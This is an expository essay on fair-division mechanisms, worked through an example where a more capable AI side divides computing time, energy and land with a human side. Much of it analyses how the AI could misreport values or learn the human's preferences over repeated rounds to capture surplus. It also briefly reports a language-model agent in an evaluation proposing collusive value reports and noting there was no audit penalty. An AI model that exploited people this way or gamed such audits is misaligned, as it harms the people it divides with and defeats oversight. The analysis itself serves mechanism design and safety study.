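# Fair division between unequal minds: misreported preferences, superior knowledge and truthful mechanisms

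## Fair division between two parties, and three ways to outthink the other

Fair division is the study of procedures for splitting goods among parties who want different things. Hugo Steinhaus introduced it as a mathematical problem in 1948, and it is now applied to problems ranging from dividing land and inheritances to cloud computing. In the best-known procedure, cut-and-choose, one party (the cutter) divides the goods into two piles and the other (the chooser) picks one. If the cutter values the two piles equally, it gets half the total value by its own estimate, whichever pile is left. The chooser gets at least half by its own estimate if it takes the pile it values more.

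That assurance leaves open what happens when one party understands the other far better than the other understands it. Suppose a human side, H, and an AI side, A, must divide a stock of computing time, energy and land. They have agreed on a procedure, and both know its rules. But A reasons much better than H and can predict what H wants before H states it. How much more than half can A take, and what does H keep whatever A does? Would a procedure in which lying never pays off protect H, and what would be lost by using it?

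There are several reasons to expect such a division. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that human-level AI systems will by default pursue goals that people do not share, which will put the two in strategic competition. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machine minds whose interests count morally and which might have strong claims to scarce resources. The same problem, with the same arithmetic, arises if an AI system wants nothing for itself and acts for a client. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) notes that AI agents may soon represent people and organizations, so an unfair allocation among the agents can become an unfair distribution among the people they represent.

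### Valuations and fair shares

Each party has a private valuation, which gives each good a number for how much it is worth to that party. Each party's numbers add up to 100 (much of the literature uses 1). Values are additive, so a set of goods is worth the sum of their values, and a quarter of a good is worth a quarter of its value. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) uses this model. The model doesn't fit goods that are useful only together, like a computer and the power to run it.

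A division is proportional if each party values its own share at 50 or more. It is envy-free if neither party would rather have the other's share. With two parties and nothing left over, these conditions are equivalent. If H values its own share at s, it values A's share at 100 − s, so H feels no envy exactly when s ≥ 100 − s, which means s ≥ 50. The same goes for A.

Bu, Song and Tao (2021), in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*, state this equivalence on the condition that the parties receive everything. If two parties halve a single good worth 30 out of 100 to each of them and destroy the rest, neither envies the other, yet each has only 15, less than the proportional 50. With more than two parties, a proportional division may not be envy-free. Among three, someone with 34 out of 100 has a proportional share but may envy a neighbour who holds 60.

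Both tests assume that the goods are divisible. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) points out that when two parties want the same indivisible object, no division is envy-free or proportional, because one of them must go without. If the object were divisible, giving each party half would satisfy both tests.

A division that is fair in this sense can still be wasteful. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division is better for one party without being worse for the other. According to *Developments in Multi-Agent Fair Allocation* (2019), divisible goods can always be divided in a way that is both envy-free and Pareto efficient.

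Much of the theory replaces the list of goods with a cake, the interval from 0 to 1. The cake stands for anything that can be cut anywhere and whose parts differ, such as a strip of land or a day of broadcasting time. Each party has a value density f over the interval, and the value of a piece S is the area under f over S, ∫_S f(x)dx. A party's balanced cut is the point where it values the left and right pieces equally.

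### A running example

Let there be three goods, X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to H | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Worth to A | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The simplest fair division halves every good. H gets 25 + 15 + 10 = 50 and A gets 10 + 15 + 25 = 50. Neither envies the other, but both gain if H trades its half of Z for A's half of X. Each gives up something it values at 10 and receives something it values at 25. H then has X and half of Y, A has Z and the other half of Y, and each values its own share at 65.

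No further trade can help both, because the goods are divided according to the ratio of H's value to A's value, which is 2.5 for X, 1 for Y and 0.4 for Z. With the goods ordered from the highest ratio to the lowest, H gets everything before some cutoff and A gets everything after it. The cutoff may fall within a good. Aziz and colleagues show that any such division is Pareto efficient. When the ratios all differ, as they do here, only one efficient division is also equitable, which means it gives both parties the same number of points. In the example, that division splits Y in half.

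The surplus is 30 points, the difference between 65 + 65 and 50 + 50. It exists only because H and A value the goods differently. If both had valued them at 50, 30 and 20, every complete division would have added up to 100, and one side could have gained only if the other lost.

Moving the dividing line through Y shifts the surplus from one party to the other, 3 points for each tenth of Y. At one end, H gets only X, and the shares are worth 50 to H and 80 to A. At the other end, H gets all of X and Y, and the shares are worth 80 to H and 50 to A. Every one of these divisions is envy-free and efficient, so the standard tests don't determine who gets the surplus, and a cleverer party can try to capture it.

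The example also works as a cake in which X, Y and Z lie side by side, each taking up a third of the interval. H's density is 150 over X, 90 over Y and 60 over Z, and A's is 60, 90 and 150. H's balanced cut falls at 1/3 and A's at 2/3. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (Bhattacharya and Khare, 2026) considers divisions in which each party gets a single interval. It proves that such a division is envy-free and efficient exactly when the cut lies between the two balanced cuts and the left piece goes to the party whose balanced cut is further left. Here that means a cut anywhere in Y, and a cut at 1/2 gives each party 65.

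### Reported values and true values

Whoever runs a procedure cannot observe the parties' valuations, only what they report or do. A mechanism is a rule that turns reports into a division, and a misreport is any stated valuation, cut or choice that does not reflect the party's true preferences. An honest party acts on its true valuation without trying to outguess the other side. An informed party knows all or part of the other's valuation and uses that knowledge.

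The tests of fairness and the incentive to lie run on different numbers. Bu and colleagues spell this out: a mechanism counts as fair if its divisions are fair by the reported valuations, while a lie pays if it leaves the liar better off by its true valuation. Suppose A copies H and reports 50, 30 and 20. On paper the two sides now want the same things and there is no surplus to share. Giving X to H, and Y and Z to A, looks like an even split with 50 for each. But Y and Z are really worth 80 to A. (Whether a particular procedure would arrive at this split depends on its rules, especially its rule for ties.)

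H still has 50 in this case. If a mechanism always returns a division that is envy-free by the reports, a truthful report guarantees H a share worth at least 50 to H, whatever A reports. In the example, this guarantee limits H's loss from A's misreporting to 15 points compared with the equitable division (from 65 to 50), and A's gain to 15 (from 65 to 80).

A stronger protection would make the lie pointless. A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as every alternative, whatever the other party does. A mechanism is strategyproof, or truthful, if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for both parties. Write v for a party's true valuation, v′ for any misreport, r for the other side's report, and M(v, r) for the share that the party then receives. The condition is

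v(M(v, r)) ≥ v(M(v′, r)) for every v, v′ and r.

Halving every good is strategyproof because the division does not depend on the reports, but it gives up the entire surplus. Mechanisms designed to capture that surplus face impossibility theorems, such as Bhattacharya and Khare's result that strategyproofness, envy-freeness and efficiency conflict once the possible preferences have three different balanced cuts. Halving every good does not work on a cake, because the parties' reports also determine where one "good" ends and the next begins.

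Fixing each party's total at 100 blocks one kind of lie, claiming to want everything more. An exchange in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of language models, shows what can happen without a fixed total. Two agents were to share tokens in proportion to the values they committed to. One agent's true value was 1 and the other's was 80, so honest reports would have given the first agent 1/81 of the tokens. That agent proposed that both commit to 10, which would give it half, and mentioned that the penalty in an audit was zero.

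Even on a common scale, 65 points for H and 65 for A need not mean equal benefit. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing two minds takes some further convention. A convention that gives every agent an equal say may weight a digital thermostat the same as a psychologically complex mind. This problem affects the equitable division, which compares the parties' totals, but not envy-freeness or proportionality, which each party judges by its own numbers alone. It is safer to use 65 and 65 as a fixed reference point for measuring how far a misreport shifts the outcome than to treat it as what each side deserves.

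### Three kinds of advantage

"Outthinking" the other side can mean knowing its valuation, being able to compute the best misreport, or knowing more about the goods. A very capable AI might have all three advantages, but in practice a party can have one without the others, and each calls for different protections.

Delgosha and Gohari (2012), in *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake*, model three ways a party can learn the other's valuation: sharing information before the division, spying, and watching the other's choices when the division repeats. A party could also predict the valuation from personal data. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built a language-model agent from each interview. The agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people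 matched their own answers two weeks later.

That figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so if someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent at 85% of that level gets 68% right. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes such "digital twins" as lossy by design, and survey attitudes are not exact values for goods. Still, partial knowledge may help a good deal, and full knowledge certainly does. In cut-and-choose, a cutter who knows the chooser's valuation can leave the chooser only just satisfied and keep the rest. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) calls the amount the cutter can get this way the cutter's Stackelberg value.

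Computing the best misreport is a separate skill. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, had 131 people divide cakes against computer opponents that always played truthfully. Participants divided each cake seven times, and the experimenters revealed the opponents' preferences in the last two rounds. People learned to exploit what they knew in some procedures, but knowing more did not always raise their payoff. Some who had benefited from cutting a little further to the right did the same in procedures where the profitable shift was to the left.

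About 80% of them tried at least one manipulation that was bound to hurt them. A typical one was to see the partner take the right-hand piece, then cut further to the left the next time. This enlarges the piece the partner already preferred, so the partner takes it again and the cutter keeps less than before.

Language models do not automatically follow the incentives either. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested them in matching markets, which pair participants such as workers and employers according to reported preferences. The models did not always report more truthfully under TTC, a strategyproof mechanism, than under one that is not strategyproof. It would be rash to assume that a much more capable system would make the same mistakes. With two parties and three goods, finding the best misreport takes a few lines of arithmetic.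 Longer procedures require more calculation, which probably gives a better reasoner a larger advantage.

A's remaining advantage is knowing more about the goods. H may know its own wants perfectly and still be wrong about what Z is. Suppose H values Z at 20 because it has not heard about the ore under the land. A strategyproof mechanism does not correct this mistake. It makes A's true valuation its best report whatever H reports, so A gains nothing from knowing H's valuation or computing clever lies, but H may still honestly report a mistaken valuation.

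Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotguns and Deadlocks*, studied this kind of ignorance in a procedure similar to cut-and-choose. When two co-owners of a business fall out, one names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. In their laboratory experiment, only one owner knew what the business was worth. When the less-informed owner had to name the price, the outcomes were inequitable, because the other owner could buy if the price was too low and sell if it was too high. When the better-informed owner had to name the price, that owner revealed the true value and the outcomes were equitable.

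## One round of cut-and-choose: what knowing the other side's values is worth

In cut-and-choose, only the cutter can gain from knowing the other side's values. The chooser sees two piles and takes the one it values more, and knowing the cutter's tastes can't improve that choice. The cutter's result depends on which pile the chooser takes, so a cutter that can predict the choice can use that prediction to decide how to divide the goods.

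### An honest cut and an informed cut

Suppose A cuts and H chooses. An honest A makes two piles that it values at 50 each. If it keeps the goods whole, it can only do this by putting Z in one pile and X and Y in the other. H takes X and Y, worth 80 to H, and A gets Z, worth 50 to A. If A instead halves every good, each side gets 50.

Now suppose A knows H's valuation. A wants H to take a pile that A values as little as possible, but H will only take a pile that H values at 50 or more. So for each good, A needs to divide its own value by H's, which gives the number of points A gives up for each point H receives.

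| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Worth to H | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Cost to A per point for H | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

To make the best cut, A starts with everything in its own pile and moves goods into H's pile, in order from the lowest ratio of A's value to H's value, until H just prefers that pile. Here X alone makes H's pile worth 50 to H, so A stops and keeps Y and Z, which are worth 80 to A.

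To see why no other cut does better, suppose A had put half of Z in H's pile and kept a fifth of X. Each is worth 10 to H, so H would be indifferent if A swapped them, while A would give up 4 points and gain 25. A can make a swap like this whenever A gives away any of a high-ratio good while keeping some of a low-ratio one.

The rule usually splits one good and leaves the others whole. If H's values had been 40, 35 and 25, X alone would have been worth less than half to H, and A would have had to add two sevenths of Y to H's pile, keeping about 71 points. In the running example X is worth exactly half to H, so nothing needs splitting, but H is indifferent between the piles. A can make H prefer the pile with X by adding one hundredth of Y to it. The piles are then worth 50.3 and 49.7 to H, and A gives up 0.3 points.

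The 80 points are A's Stackelberg value. *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* (Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) defines this value, for a single cut of a cake, as what the cutter gets by cutting where the chooser values both pieces equally, if the chooser breaks the tie in the cutter's favor. For H, that point is at 1/3, where X ends, and the piece to the right of it is worth 80 to A.

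The single cut does as well as the ratio rule here only because the goods lie in order of their ratios. If the cake ran Y, X, Z from left to right, H's balanced cut would fall two fifths of the way through X, and A could get only 62. With two cuts, A could give H the middle piece, X, keep both ends, and get 80 again. Brânzei and Phillips make the same point about a cutter who values the ends of a time interval and a chooser who values the centre. A limit on the number of cuts therefore limits what an informed cutter can take, by an amount that depends on the layout.

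Giving H only X is one of the example's envy-free and efficient divisions, so an auditor who knew everyone's true preferences and checked for envy would find nothing wrong. Yet H gets 30 points fewer than under the honest cut that kept the goods whole, and A gets 30 more.

H would have trouble proving anything either, since an honest cutter who happened to share H's tastes would make exactly the same piles. Two piles that H values almost equally are at most a hint that the cutter knows H's values. H could retaliate only by taking Y and Z instead of X out of spite, which an honest party, as defined here, does not threaten to do. H would lose nothing, or 0.6 points if A had added the sliver, and A's share would fall from about 80 to about 20. If A believed that H would sacrifice up to 6 points to punish a greedy cut, A would have to add a tenth of Y to H's pile, which would give H 53 points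 and A 77.

### When the human side cuts

With the roles reversed, H gets exactly 50 if it cuts honestly, whatever A knows, because both piles are worth 50 to H. What A gets depends on which equal split H offers. If H puts X in one pile and Y and Z in the other, A takes Y and Z and gets 80. If H halves every good, A gets 50. Other equal splits give A an amount in between. For example, if one pile holds four fifths of X and a third of Y, A takes the other pile and gets 74.

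| Cutter and cut | H's share | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest, whole goods (Z against X and Y) | 80 | 50 |
| A, informed (X against Y and Z) | 50 | 80 |
| H, honest, whole goods (X against Y and Z) | 50 | 80 |
| H, informed (Z against X and Y) | 80 | 50 |
| Either side, every good halved | 50 | 50 |

As the chooser, A can reach 80 without knowing anything about H, as long as H is honest. An honest H that makes a single cut through the cake cuts at its own balanced cut, which is where an informed A would have cut. Brânzei and Phillips use this to find a player's single-cut Stackelberg division with just two queries, by letting the other player cut.

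So an honest H has a reason to prefer choosing, because it gets exactly 50 as cutter but at least 50 as chooser, and more whenever the cutter is honest or guesses poorly. As cutter, though, H can deny A any gain by halving every good, which is the only cut that leaves the chooser with exactly 50 whatever the chooser's valuation. H still gets 50, but the 30 points of surplus are lost. H could instead try for some of the surplus, for example by offering X and half of Y against Z and half of Y. If A takes the second pile, both get 65. If H has misjudged A and A takes the first, H gets 35. The offer beats an honest cut on average if H thinks A is more likely than not to take the second pile.

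### A cutter that has to guess

Real cutters rarely know the other side's exact values. *Playing Divide-and-Choose Given Uncertain Preferences* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2022) models a division in which each party knows its own value for each good but only the probability distribution of the other's. The cutter decides what fraction of each good to put in each pile, the chooser takes the pile it prefers, and both maximise their expected value. A good that cannot be split can be assigned to one of the piles by lottery after the choice.

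The cutter's expected result has a simple form. Let D be the difference in value, to the cutter, between the pile it wants and the other pile. Let P be the probability that the chooser takes the pile the cutter wants. On a scale of 100, the cutter expects

50 + (½ − P) × D.

With full knowledge, P is 0 and D is 80 − 20 = 60, so A expects 80. But this cut leaves H indifferent between the two piles. If A's estimate of H's values is slightly uncertain, with errors equally likely in either direction, P jumps to ½ and A expects only 50. A therefore has to give H something extra so that H is no longer indifferent.

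How far A should back away depends on how accurate its estimate is. Suppose A estimates H's values at 50, 30 and 20, but its estimate of what H's pile is worth to H has a normally distributed error. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the error stays the same size however A splits Y. A's best cut then puts X and part of Y in H's pile.

| Typical error (standard deviation, in points) | Part of Y added to H's pile | Chance that H takes A's pile | A's expected value | H's value if the estimate is right |
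|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | about 1/5 | 2% | 73 | 56 |
| 10 | about 2/5 | 12% | 64 | 62 |

An error of 3 points still leaves A with about three quarters of the surplus, and an error of 10 leaves it with a little under half. A's uncertainty benefits H because A makes H's intended share more generous to reduce the risk that H chooses the other one. Some risk to A remains. An honest cutter is certain of 50 points, but one that gambles is assured of 50 only on average, and in the last row A has about one chance in eight of ending up with 32. As chooser, H is guaranteed at least 50 in every case.

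A cutter with full knowledge of the other side's values splits at most one good, but Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser found that an uncertain cutter often does better by splitting several. Errors about separate goods partly cancel out, as they do for an investor who holds many different shares.

Suppose A wants H's pile to look better to H by a certain margin, and all goods are worth about the same to H. A could put one whole good in H's pile, or it could split five goods, putting 60% of each in H's pile and 40% in its own, a tilt of one fifth per good. The expected margin is the same. But the variance each good contributes grows with the square of its tilt, so the five split goods together contribute 5 × (1/5)² = 1/5 as much variance as the one whole good. Splitting the goods therefore makes H much less likely to surprise A by choosing the other pile.

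In one example, the cutter values one good at 15 and five others at between 9.8 and 10.2, and thinks the chooser values each of the six at about 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut puts all of the cutter's favourite good in the pile the cutter hopes to keep, and splits each of the other five, with most of each going into the other pile. The chance that the chooser takes the pile the cutter hoped to keep is then about 8%. As the cutter's uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the best cut splits fewer goods, until it matches the cut given by the ratio rule.

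The ratio rule can mislead an uncertain cutter. In one example with three goods, the best cut keeps a smaller fraction of a good with a higher ratio than of one with a lower ratio, even though the cutter is equally unsure about both. The higher-ratio good is worth so much to the chooser in absolute terms that keeping more of it would mean giving up too much of the other goods. The cutter may also face several quite different cuts that no small adjustment improves. In another example, a cautious cut has a 1.5% risk of the wrong choice and yields about 11 points on that example's own scale, while a bolder cut has a 21% risk and yields about 12. All the cuts in between yield less than either.

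A cutter who improves its piles by trial and error could get stuck on a division that isn't the best. Computing skill therefore helps, but a cutter without it can use an algorithm from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser that tries many values of P, solves a manageable optimisation problem for each, and keeps the best answer. The algorithm gets as close to the optimum as desired in reasonable time when the cutter's uncertainty about each good follows a normal distribution. An AI system could run it in moments, and so could a person with a laptop who knew it existed.

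A risk-averse cutter leaves the chooser a more tempting pile, to reduce the chance that the chooser takes the one the cutter wants. In an example with four goods, a cutter that cares only about its average result accepts a 30% risk of this, while one whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its share accepts only 4%. An AI side that divides goods with thousands of people can reasonably care only about its average result, since its gains and losses even out, but a person dividing an inheritance once probably can't.

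### Which role is better when neither side knows the other

If a cutter who knows everything has the advantage and an honest cutter has none, the better role must depend on how much the cutter knows. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser found that it also depends heavily on the number of goods. In their main illustration, each party's value for each good is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and neither side knows anything specific about the other. A good is worth 0.5 on average, so a fair half is worth 0.25 per good.

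| Expected value per good | Cutter | Chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Two goods | 0.264 | 0.381 |
| Very many goods | 0.375 | 0.25 |

With two goods, the chooser does almost 50% better than the cutter. The cutter puts most of its favourite good in one pile, and the rest of it with the other good in the second pile. Half the time, the chooser prefers the good that the cutter likes less and gets all of it, whereas the cutter never gets all of its favourite. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that the chooser is better off with two goods whenever the values are independent draws from the same distribution, except in the trivial case where the ratio between a player's values for the two goods never varies.

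With very many goods, the positions are reversed. With 100 goods, for example, the cutter can put its 45 favourites in one pile and the other 55 in the second. It doesn't know which goods the chooser likes, but on average the chooser values the larger pile at 27.5 and the smaller at 22.5, a margin of 5. The chooser's likes and dislikes mostly cancel out over 100 goods, so the margin's standard deviation is only about 2.9. The chooser takes the smaller pile only if the margin falls 1.7 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 4%.

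The cutter's favourites are worth about 0.775 each to it, so the pile of 45 is worth nearly 35 out of an expected total of 50. After allowing for the 4% risk, the cutter expects about 34, or 68% of the total. With more goods, it can make the two piles closer in size, because the random part of the margin grows only with the square root of the number of goods. For 10,000 goods, giving the chooser 50.5% of them carries the same 4% risk. In the limit, the cutter keeps the half it likes best, with an average value of 0.75, which gives the figure of 0.375 per good when spread over all the goods. The chooser gets a half that is random with respect to its own values.

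Full knowledge would add little. If the cutter knew every one of the chooser's values and applied the ratio rule to the same random goods, it would get about 0.406 per good, or 81% of the total, against 75% for a cutter who knows only the distribution. Knowing only the distribution therefore gives the cutter four fifths of the gain that full knowledge would bring. The cutter misses the rest only because it can't tell which goods the chooser happens to want much more or much less than average.

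These results depend on errors cancelling out, and the model assumes that values are independent across goods, but people's tastes are often correlated. If H wants everything that uses electricity, a hundred electrical goods will behave more like a single good, and an estimate of a pile's value that looks safe on average could be quite wrong. Knowledge about H in particular would then be worth much more. A link between the two sides' values for the same good, such as a common market price, helps the chooser less. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove, under mild assumptions, that even with such a link the cutter is better off once there are enough goods, as long as the ratios vary.

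When the values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the crossover in their simulations comes at around 15 goods. Near that number, the better role depends on a party's particular values. A party whose values for the goods differ widely does better as the cutter, because it can concentrate on the ones it wants most, while a party that values them all about equally does better as the chooser.

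For H and A, the risks of cut-and-choose depend on how many goods are divided at once. With only three goods, A needs specific knowledge of H to do much better than half as the cutter. With hundreds, A needs only to be the cutter and have a fair idea of what people like H tend to want. H could also exploit a long list as the cutter. Splitting it into a favourite 45% and a remaining 55% takes no great intelligence, and however intelligent A is, it can only respond by taking the pile it prefers. The difficulty for H is knowing whether A's values vary independently of its own. If A wanted exactly what H wants, it would take the pile H had hoped to keep.

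In buy-sell agreements between business partners, either partner can usually become the cutter by starting the procedure after a set period. The other then has to choose, and the cutter can refuse any request to adjust the terms. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser advise that the role is more attractive to a partner the better it knows the other's preferences, and also the better the other knows its preferences. A partner whose preferences are well known has more to lose by waiting, because the other may cut first.

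### What economists proposed to do about the cutter's advantage

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had already remarked, in their work on game theory, that the cutter has the better role when preferences are known. Vincent Crawford formalised and proved this in an essay first published in 1977. In the version reprinted in his dissertation, *Essays in Economic Theory* (1983), Crawford begins by asking why so few people use a method that is simple, cheap and seemingly impartial.

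Crawford's model is more general than the additive one used so far, since it also covers goods that are worth more together than apart. A cutter who knows the chooser's preferences should make the chooser indifferent between the piles, although people commonly believed that the cutter should make itself indifferent. The outcome is always envy-free. It need not be Pareto efficient here, but under a mild assumption no other envy-free division is better for one party without being worse for the other.

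Cut-and-choose also treats the parties less equally than an equal-income competitive equilibrium, in which each party gets the same budget and buys what it likes at prices that clear the market. In the running example, this equilibrium gives each party 65. The cutter's advantage disappears when the parties have identical preferences and is small when their preferences are close. Letting the parties trade after the division does not remove the advantage.

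Nicolò and Yu write in *Strategic Divide and Choose* (2006) that the outcome is free of envy, but "the chooser envies the role of the divider". They object to the obvious remedy, tossing a coin for the role, because it replaces a division with a lottery between two lopsided ones, and that lottery can be inefficient if one party dislikes risk more than the other. In the running example, two informed parties would each have an equal chance of getting 80 or 50, and a cautious party might prefer a certain 60.

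A more serious problem arises when only one side is informed. H gets 50 if A wins the toss, and also gets 50 if H wins it and cuts honestly. The coin gives both sides the same chance to cut, but H's lack of knowledge is a disadvantage in either role.

Nicolò and Yu's own remedy is to repeat the procedure on a shrinking cake. One party proposes a cut and says which side it wants. The other can take either piece, which ends the division, or propose a different cut. The first party can then take either piece of the new cut or let both proposals stand. If both stand, each party receives the part that only it claimed, and they divide the disputed middle in the same way.

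Suppose the running example is a cake and the two parties know each other's values. In the first round, H receives 70% of X and A receives 70% of Z. In the second, each gets the rest of its favourite good and a fifth of Y. They then split the rest of Y equally, and both end with 65. In Nicolò and Yu's analysis, it makes no difference who moves first, and both parties still do better than an ordinary chooser if the procedure stops after a fixed number of rounds.

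This result also depends on what H knows. Each party has a way to secure half, so H can still guarantee itself 50. But if H moves first, knows nothing about A, and plays safe by proposing its own balanced cut, A takes the right-hand piece at once and gets 80. If A moves first, H can gain by making a counter-proposal, but if it asks for too much, A will take the piece that H wanted. H needs some idea of A's values to judge how much it can ask for.

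*Divide-and-Permute* (Thomson 2004) takes away the cutter's power to dictate the division. Two parties each propose a division, and every party can then swap the shares around. If the proposals match, the parties end up with an envy-free division. In the two-party version, both get nothing if the proposals differ. Any envy-free division can be an equilibrium, including the one that gives H 50 and A 80, so the rule does not settle who gets the surplus. It also removes H's guarantee, since A can reduce both sides to zero by refusing to agree. A party that can commit itself to one proposal would have a strong bargaining position.

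Another approach is to auction the cutter's role. *Efficient Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations over a Single Good* (LiCalzi and Nicolò, 2005) describes a scheme that Crawford published in 1979 and Gabrielle Demange refined in 1984. The parties bid for the right to propose a division. If the other party rejects the winner's proposal, they split everything equally and the winner gives the other party an additional amount equal to the winning bid. A high bid therefore obliges the winner to make a generous offer.

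Suppose the bids are fractions of the whole stock of goods. If A wins with a bid of 15%, H can secure 50 + 15 = 65 by rejecting the proposal, so A has to offer H at least 65, which leaves A with 65 as well. Neither party then cares who wins. Both would prefer to divide if the winning bid were lower, and to choose if it were higher. *Fair Division with money and prices* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) studies a version for indivisible goods in which the parties can pay each other in cash. They bid for the divider's role and then bid again on the divider's shares.

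Auctioning the role of proposer makes A give something up for its advantage only if H bids against it, and H has to know A's values to work out what the role is worth. In Crawford's scheme, if H bids nothing, A can win with a bid near zero, and H gets about 50. H could instead bid 15% without knowing A's values, but if it wins and A rejects its proposal, H gets 35.

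## Repeated division: learning the other side's values from its choices

When two parties repeatedly divide the same kind of goods, such as each day's computing time, the cutter can start out knowing nothing about the chooser and learn from its choices.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler gave an early example in a 1995 book on repeated games. Their cake is uniform apart from one cherry. The cutter doesn't care about the cherry, but the chooser might like it, and the cutter knows how likely that is. The cutter must cut in one of two places, and both sides act at the same time. A chooser that always picks the piece with the cherry soon reveals that it likes the cherry.

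Brânzei and colleagues drop most of these restrictions. In each of T rounds, a new, identical cake arrives. A cuts it once, anywhere, and H sees the cut and takes the left or the right piece. A knows nothing about H at the start but remembers every choice H makes. Neither side's values change. H is simplest to analyse when it is predictable, meaning that it takes the piece it values more in every round.

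### A search in six cuts

Suppose A values only length, so that any tenth of the cake is worth 10 to A, and H's balanced cut is at 0.3, with H's value spread evenly on each side, 50 over the first 0.3 and 50 over the rest. A starts by cutting at its own balanced cut, 0.5. H takes the left piece, so H's balanced cut must lie to the left of 0.5. A then cuts at the midpoint of the range where H's balanced cut could still be, and repeats.

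| Round | A cuts at | H takes | A's share | H's share | H's balanced cut is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | left | 50 | 64.3 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | right | 25 | 58.3 | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | left | 62.5 | 55.4 | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | left | 68.8 | 50.9 | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | right | 28.1 | 53.1 | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | right | 29.7 | 50.5 | 0.2969 and 0.3125 |

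A can now stop searching and cut at 0.3125 every time. H takes the left piece, worth 50.9 to H, and leaves A with 68.8, close to A's Stackelberg value of 70.

A averages only 44 over the six rounds of its search, less than the 50 it would have got by cutting honestly. It makes up the difference by the eighth round, and over 100 rounds it averages 67.3 while H averages 51.2. If A had cut honestly, at 0.5, H would have got 64.3 every round. H therefore loses about 13 points a round to A's learning, although H never gets less than 50.

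The running example works the same way. If X, Y and Z lie side by side and each of A's cuts halves the remaining stretch by A's own valuation, the fifth cut already gives A 78 of the possible 80.

### Measuring what the cutter misses

Regret measures how much a party loses by not knowing, or not doing, the best thing from the start. A's regret is what it would have received by getting its Stackelberg value in every round, minus what it received. In the example, that is 70T minus A's total. The six search rounds added 156 points to A's regret, and each later round adds 1.25.

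A could search for longer. A may lose up to about 42 points in each extra search round, because H may take the larger piece, but each extra round also halves A's loss in all the rounds that follow. After about log₂ T search rounds, the stretch that could contain H's balanced cut is only about 1/T of the cake, so A's total loss over the remaining rounds is at most a fixed amount.

Brânzei and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that A can keep its regret to O(log T), or at most a constant times log T. A series a thousand times longer needs only about ten more search rounds. A's average therefore approaches its Stackelberg value quickly, and H's approaches 50.

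### A chooser that sometimes takes the worse piece

H can make its values harder for A to learn by sometimes taking the piece it values less. When A cuts close to H's balanced cut, H loses very little by doing this and A loses a great deal. If A cuts at 0.31, the pieces are worth 50.7 and 49.3 to H. H loses 1.4 points by taking the right-hand piece, but A gets 31 instead of 69.

A can respond by repeating each cut many times and going by the piece H chooses more often. To mislead A about a cut, H has to take the worse piece at least half the time, which soon loses H a lot of value unless the cut is very near H's balanced cut. The strategy of Brânzei and colleagues tests five evenly spaced cuts at each stage. It then keeps half of the remaining stretch, with a margin on either side in case H misled A about the cut nearest H's balanced cut.

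How well this works depends on H's regret, the total value H gives up compared with always taking the better piece. If H's regret is at most on the order of T^α, for some α below 1 that A knows, A can keep its own regret to about T^((1+α)/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Some choosers can force A to lose that much.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 rounds and H acts as if its balanced cut were at 0.31 instead of 0.30. H is willing to take the worse piece 100 times when A cuts between the two points, and loses at most 143 points in all by doing so. If A keeps cutting there, A loses about 3,900 points before H gives in. If A avoids that strip, it gets 69 points instead of 70 in every round and loses 10,000 in total. That is only one point a round, so a deception in which H gives up so few of its own points barely protects it.

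H can do much better if A doesn't know how much H is willing to give up. Suppose H's balanced cut is at 5/6, but H chooses as if it were at 2/3. A then settles just short of 2/3 and gets about 67 instead of 83. To detect the pretense, A would have to cut repeatedly between 2/3 and 5/6. But if H's balanced cut really were at 2/3, each of those cuts would leave A with less than a third of the cake. So a cutter that does well against a chooser whose balanced cut really is at 2/3 makes these test cuts too rarely to detect that H is pretending.

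H loses almost nothing by acting this way, since A rarely cuts where H would have to take the worse piece. If H's value is spread evenly on each side of 5/6, H gets 60 a round instead of 50. Brânzei and colleagues show that A can still approach its Stackelberg value without knowing H's limit, but possibly very slowly, with regret as high as T/log T. Any strategy that does substantially better against some choosers loses a fixed amount per round against others.

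For this to work, H has to know on which side of its own balanced cut A's balanced cut is, because H gains only by pretending to be closer to A. It also has to keep pretending. In the laboratory study, human cutters often got the direction of a profitable shift wrong.

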